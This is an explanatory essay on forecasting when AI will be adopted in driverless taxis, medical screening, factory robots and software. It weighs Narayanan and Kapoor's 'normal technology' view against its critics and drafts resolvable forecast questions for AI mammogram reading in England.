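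Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional questions, particularly about how timelines would change under different policies. They want governments to agree in advance on signs that should make them revise their plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research.

The 2024 study measured how informative the superforecasters thought the questions were, not whether the answers made their forecasts more accurate. Researchers could find that out within a few years for forecasts about taxis or breast screening, but they would have to wait most of a century for forecasts of extinction by 2100.

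## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Nobody will be able to score most of these forecasts for years, but we can already compare what has happened in the four fields. Each field contains many settings, so the table covers one from each. The share for software comes from a Stack Overflow survey of programmers, at least a year old, cited in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

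| Setting | First convincing demonstration | First permitted use | Latest known share of use | Growth once open | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis, United States | November 2007, at the Urban Challenge | October 2020 | About 1% of ride-hailing trips | Little for two and a half years, then fiftyfold in under three | Reliability until 2020, then permits, cars and depots |
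| Diabetic eye screening with no doctor, United States | A trial of 900 patients, before April 2018 | April 2018 | Probably well under 1% of people with diabetes | 15,097 insurance claims in about five years | Payment and the cost of cameras |
| Factory robots, worldwide | 1961 | 1961, with no permit needed | 132 robots per 10,000 workers | Installations up about 9% a year since 2015 | Cost for repetitive work, reliability for varied work |
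| AI coding tools | March 2025, for tasks that take a person an hour | The day each model comes out | 62% of programmers | Code changes per developer doubled at one company | Review and other steps that AI doesn't speed up |

In every case, people began with an easy version of the job. Waymo opened in dry suburbs with wide streets, and the eye-screening system accepts only adults whose eye photographs are sharp. Car companies put welding robots behind fences, and programmers used AI for short pieces of code long before it could handle an hour's work. Permission to operate wasn't enough to make driverless taxis or eye screening grow quickly.

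The cases have little else in common, and no single adoption delay would fit even these four. Taxis reached public use thirteen years after the demonstration, while the gap was short for eye screening and close to zero for software. Waymo's weekly rides doubled about every seven months between 2024 and early 2026, whereas robot installations double about every eight years.

The table would look very different if it covered other settings in the same fields. A medical row about AI scribes would show thousands of doctors using a tool within ten weeks, while a factory row about humanoids on a mixed assembly line would be nearly empty.

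### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades

The best-known explanation for these delays comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if the technology improves very quickly.

*AI as Normal Technology* divides progress into four stages. Invention produces a method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into a product, such as a code editor. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require changes to organisations, laws and habits. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure: benchmarks for methods, trials with real users for products, surveys for adoption,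 and economic statistics for diffusion. A benchmark score is therefore weak evidence about the later stages. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their argument about speed with the harm that mistakes can cause. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as judging who might commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple formulas that statisticians had known for decades, and none used the transformers behind today's chatbots. Simple formulas are easier to check before use. Epic's sepsis model was more complicated, and one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In testing, it was therefore partly detecting sepsis that doctors were already treating, which doesn't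 help a doctor who hasn't noticed it yet. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that slow adoption will remain normal wherever errors have serious consequences.

AI can be capable long before it is reliable, and "AI as Normal Technology" argues that developers often need real-world use to close the gap. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, took only a few hours to teach itself to play chess better than any person, because it could lose millions of games without hurting anyone. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because companies had to keep each round of practice small enough to be safe. Many workplaces may need their own cycle of practice and correction, since much of what employees know isn't written down and companies don't want to share private data.

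Finally, people and organisations take time to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that generative AI is spreading faster than personal computers did, since computers cost far more to try and people may have used them more intensively. They expect AI to affect different sectors on different timescales, so their argument supports forecasting sectors separately as well as forecasting late dates.

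### How well the argument fits the four fields

Self-driving taxis fit most of the argument, since Waymo had to learn about rare events on real roads. It had to repeat this slow learning for freeways and snow, though apparently not for each new city with mild weather.

The fast growth in rides can still fit a technology that takes decades, depending on when we start counting. If Waymo's 1% share of American ride-hailing doubled every 11 months, as its rides did most recently, it would reach 50% early in 2032. That would be 24 years after the Urban Challenge and 11 years after Phoenix opened. Growth may well be slower, but even at that speed Narayanan and Kapoor could count from the Urban Challenge and say that taxis took decades, while a critic could count from Phoenix and say that they took about one decade.

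Eye screening and welding robots spread slowly mainly because of payment and set-up costs, which have little to do with safety. Both cases support the claim that adoption is slow, but they suggest that safety is only one of several causes.

Epic's model and the early mammogram software fit worst, because hospitals and clinics adopted both before anyone had shown that they worked well. Apparently, even careful institutions adopt unproven tools when a familiar supplier offers them or someone else pays.

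The gap between capability and reliability matters less when a person checks the output. A model that succeeds half the time at a long task can still help a programmer who tests its code, but an unsupervised car or prescription service has to be right nearly every time. In driving, medicine and software, the degree of supervision therefore seems to be a better guide than the field to how long deployment will take.

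### Replies from people who expect faster adoption

One reply is that software spreads without new machines or buildings, so the boldest users determine how fast it is adopted. AI Futures Project points out that a hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis model while its doctors open ChatGPT. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. "Clinical decisions" is a much broader category than second opinions, and the studies may have reached different kinds of doctors. Any estimate of how fast doctors are adopting AI therefore needs to specify the task.

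In *Lab vs. Life*, which sets out the assumptions behind the slow view, Steve Newman suggests that bold users might adopt AI first and take business from cautious rivals. The bold users could be start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws. Such a shift has not happened with driverless taxis, where Cruise expanded more aggressively than Waymo and lost its permits. It is more plausible in software, where most mistakes are easy to undo.

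Critics also object to the comparison with personal computers. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that AI is more like social media, search engines or smartphones, which spread in years, and that surveys of adults miss much of business use. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having access to a product is different from using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. ChatGPT's early growth also slowed, and it apparently took about a year to go from 100 million to 200 million users. These figures are now old, and AI companies' revenue has since grown very quickly, so many customers clearly value AI enough to pay for it.

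The argument for a single date also relies on a second reply, that advanced AI could speed up its own adoption. Sarma and colleagues describe a version in which competition between companies and between countries would add to the pressure to adopt. AI Futures Project thinks AI companies could use superintelligent AI to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape.

It also rejects the idea that learning to drive has to take decades. A teenager learns in a few months, so self-driving cars may have progressed slowly only because today's AI needs too much data. This is a good objection to any fixed limit on how fast AI can learn, but a car that has learned to drive safely still has to be proven safe. At the American rate of 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about a 5% chance of covering 230 million miles without a death. A car that never caused a death would therefore have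 to drive about that far to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than people. Better AI could shorten this distance only if regulators accepted other evidence, such as simulations or minor crashes.

A third reply is that the recorded delays came from weak systems. AI Futures Project calls the prediction formulas a relic of the 2010s, when they were among the few useful kinds of AI. Weak systems explain why hospitals got little from Epic's model, but England's wait for its own trial of AI-supported mammography comes from how much evidence the health service wants. Still, reading mammograms is a narrow ability, and nobody has yet seen how institutions would treat AI that could do a whole job.

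The essay by oliviahelens makes a different point, that the slowness of institutions is evidence about the institutions and not about the technology. It accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It mainly disagrees with them about how profoundly AI will eventually change human life. Someone could agree with the essay about that and still expect driverless taxis and AI scan readers to spread slowly.

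### What would change either side's mind

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified in their guide that they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's view of their argument. They mostly dismiss recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, because they think it couldn't remove obstacles outside the laboratory. But they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens.

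*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) gives that exception more prominence. It defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, and adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to study the obstacles between AI's abilities and its effects. They still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than capabilities do.

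Some of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's claims about capability have held up poorly. In 2025 they wrote that AI developers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but by October 2026 METR had found that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. They also predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, and AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. Neither result refutes their claim about adoption, which they meant to hold however fast AI improves.

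Sarma and colleagues doubt that current evidence can settle the dispute, because it fits both views. Flat economic statistics could mean that AI is spreading slowly or that it is in the early part of a J-curve. Self-reports aren't reliable either. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Current tools are much better, but people may still misjudge how much they help.

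The most informative settings are those where mistakes have serious consequences and AI has already met the required standard. If unsupervised AI went from meeting that standard to doing a tenth of the work within a year or two in several such settings, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Their opponents' view would be in serious doubt if AI companies automated their research in 2027 and, five years later, driverless taxis, AI scan reading and factory robots had spread no faster than people expected beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept this kind of test. They plan to track when AI agents become capable enough to have large effects in various fields, and acknowledge that their claims about other barriers will then face a much harder test.

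For now, their account fits unsupervised work with serious consequences, while their critics are closer to right about supervised software work. The idea that advanced AI will remove the obstacles to its own use is still largely untested.

### How the forecasts divided the question

The forecasters in the earlier cases divided AI in different ways, and each method left something out.

| Forecasts | Divided by | Left unclear |
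|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey of AI researchers | Task and occupation | Where machines would do the work, and whether some people were thinking of use |
| Brooks's list of 2018 | Place, conditions of service and stage of development | How much remote help a driverless car may have, and how likely each event is in a given year |
| Metaculus on general AI | Four tests for a single system | What a system that passes could do outside the tests |
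| Metaculus on American jobs | Occupation | How much of the change AI would cause |
| LEAP | Field of use | Which places and users make up the national figure |

None of the forecasts covered all five parts of a deployment context. Brooks came closest, but he omitted supervision, and that omission caused most of the problems with his taxi forecast.

Forecasters who want clear resolution criteria often have to choose a narrower target than the one people care about. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity", which forecasters thought 95% likely by 2040. It was really about exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Sarma and colleagues think narrowing tends to make dates earlier, because narrow targets are easier to reach. The model car in the general AI question probably made dates later. Forecasts for a single setting largely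 avoid this problem, because the narrow event is the one the planner wants to know about.

### Writing a forecast for one setting

Suppose that a health service wants to know when AI will replace radiologists in breast screening. As it stands, nobody could score an answer. A usable version would specify:

- **Task:** deciding that a screening mammogram shows no sign of cancer, so that the woman gets the all-clear.
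- **Place:** England's breast screening programme.
- **Supervision:** nobody looks at the mammograms that the software clears, and radiologists read all the others.
- **Permission:** the programme allows this as routine care, outside any research trial.
- **Share of use:** the software clears at least 25% of all mammograms over 12 consecutive months.
- **Resolution source:** the programme's published statistics or, if they don't count these mammograms separately, the health service's reply to a freedom of information request.

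Several of these details guard against problems in the earlier cases. The 12-month requirement rules out a service that opens and soon stops, as Waymo's freeway rides did. The question excludes trials because England's current one is large enough to be mistaken for widespread adoption. If neither source provides a figure within a year of the deadline, the question should be cancelled, since resolving it as "no" would penalize forecasters for a gap in the records.

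The capability question could be:

*By the end of 2029, will an independent study of at least 100,000 stored English mammograms show that software can clear at least 25% of them, while the whole arrangement misses at most 20% more cancers than two radiologists did?*

The MASAI researchers set the 20% margin for interval cancers, and a programme that planned to remove the radiologist might want a stricter one. The study would need at least three years of records after each scan, to cover the time until the next invitation. Stored scans are a reasonable test here because no radiologist would see the ones that the software cleared, so the software couldn't change how anyone read them. Using stored scans would also be much faster than running a trial with new patients. If the last women joined England's trial in late 2029, researchers would have to wait until late 2032 to count all their interval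 cancers.

The adoption question would then have two versions:

*If the study gives that result by the end of 2029, will the programme reach the 25% share by the end of 2034? If it doesn't, will the programme reach it anyway?*

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of "yes" on the capability question, and gives adoption a 30% chance if the answer is yes and 5% if it is no. The overall chance of adoption by 2034 is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 22.5%. A health service that saw only the 70% might start cutting training posts, even though the forecaster thinks the programme will probably still need radiologists to read nearly every mammogram in 2034.

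The forecaster should give probabilities for several deadlines, such as 2030, 2034 and 2040, so that the forecast can lose marks if the event comes either earlier or later than predicted. Another screening programme could use the same questions with the place, number of readers and years of follow-up changed. The difference between the two sets of answers would show how much the place matters.

### Which decisions need which forecast

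Security measures should be timed to AI capability, because attackers don't need a regulator's permission or a new billing code. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with many of their critics on this point, and wrote in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that an attacker can cause harm without the slow process of organisational adoption. Unlike some critics, they would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict what companies can release. Sarma and colleagues recommend that security planners assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building unnecessary testing facilities would do much less harm than being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability. They also recommend checking whether a new capability would help attackers more than defenders.

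Training and labour policy can mostly follow observed use, but new doctors take years to train, so planners also need forecasts of use some years ahead. Sarma and colleagues describe an exception in which AI automates a wide range of office work so quickly that retraining might fail because there would be too few new jobs to retrain for. A labour ministry should prepare for that possibility even if it bases most of its spending on current employment figures.

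Regulators and health services partly determine the outcomes they want to forecast, so they need a conditional forecast for each choice open to them. Sarma and colleagues think officials have made little use of forecasts partly because most don't show how a decision would change the result.

The same hospital may need both kinds of forecast. Criminals could use a new model to attack its computers as soon as they got hold of it, so its security staff should follow what the most capable models can do, including unreleased ones. Its radiology department should watch how many scans similar hospitals let software clear without a doctor, and keep training radiologists until that number starts to rise.
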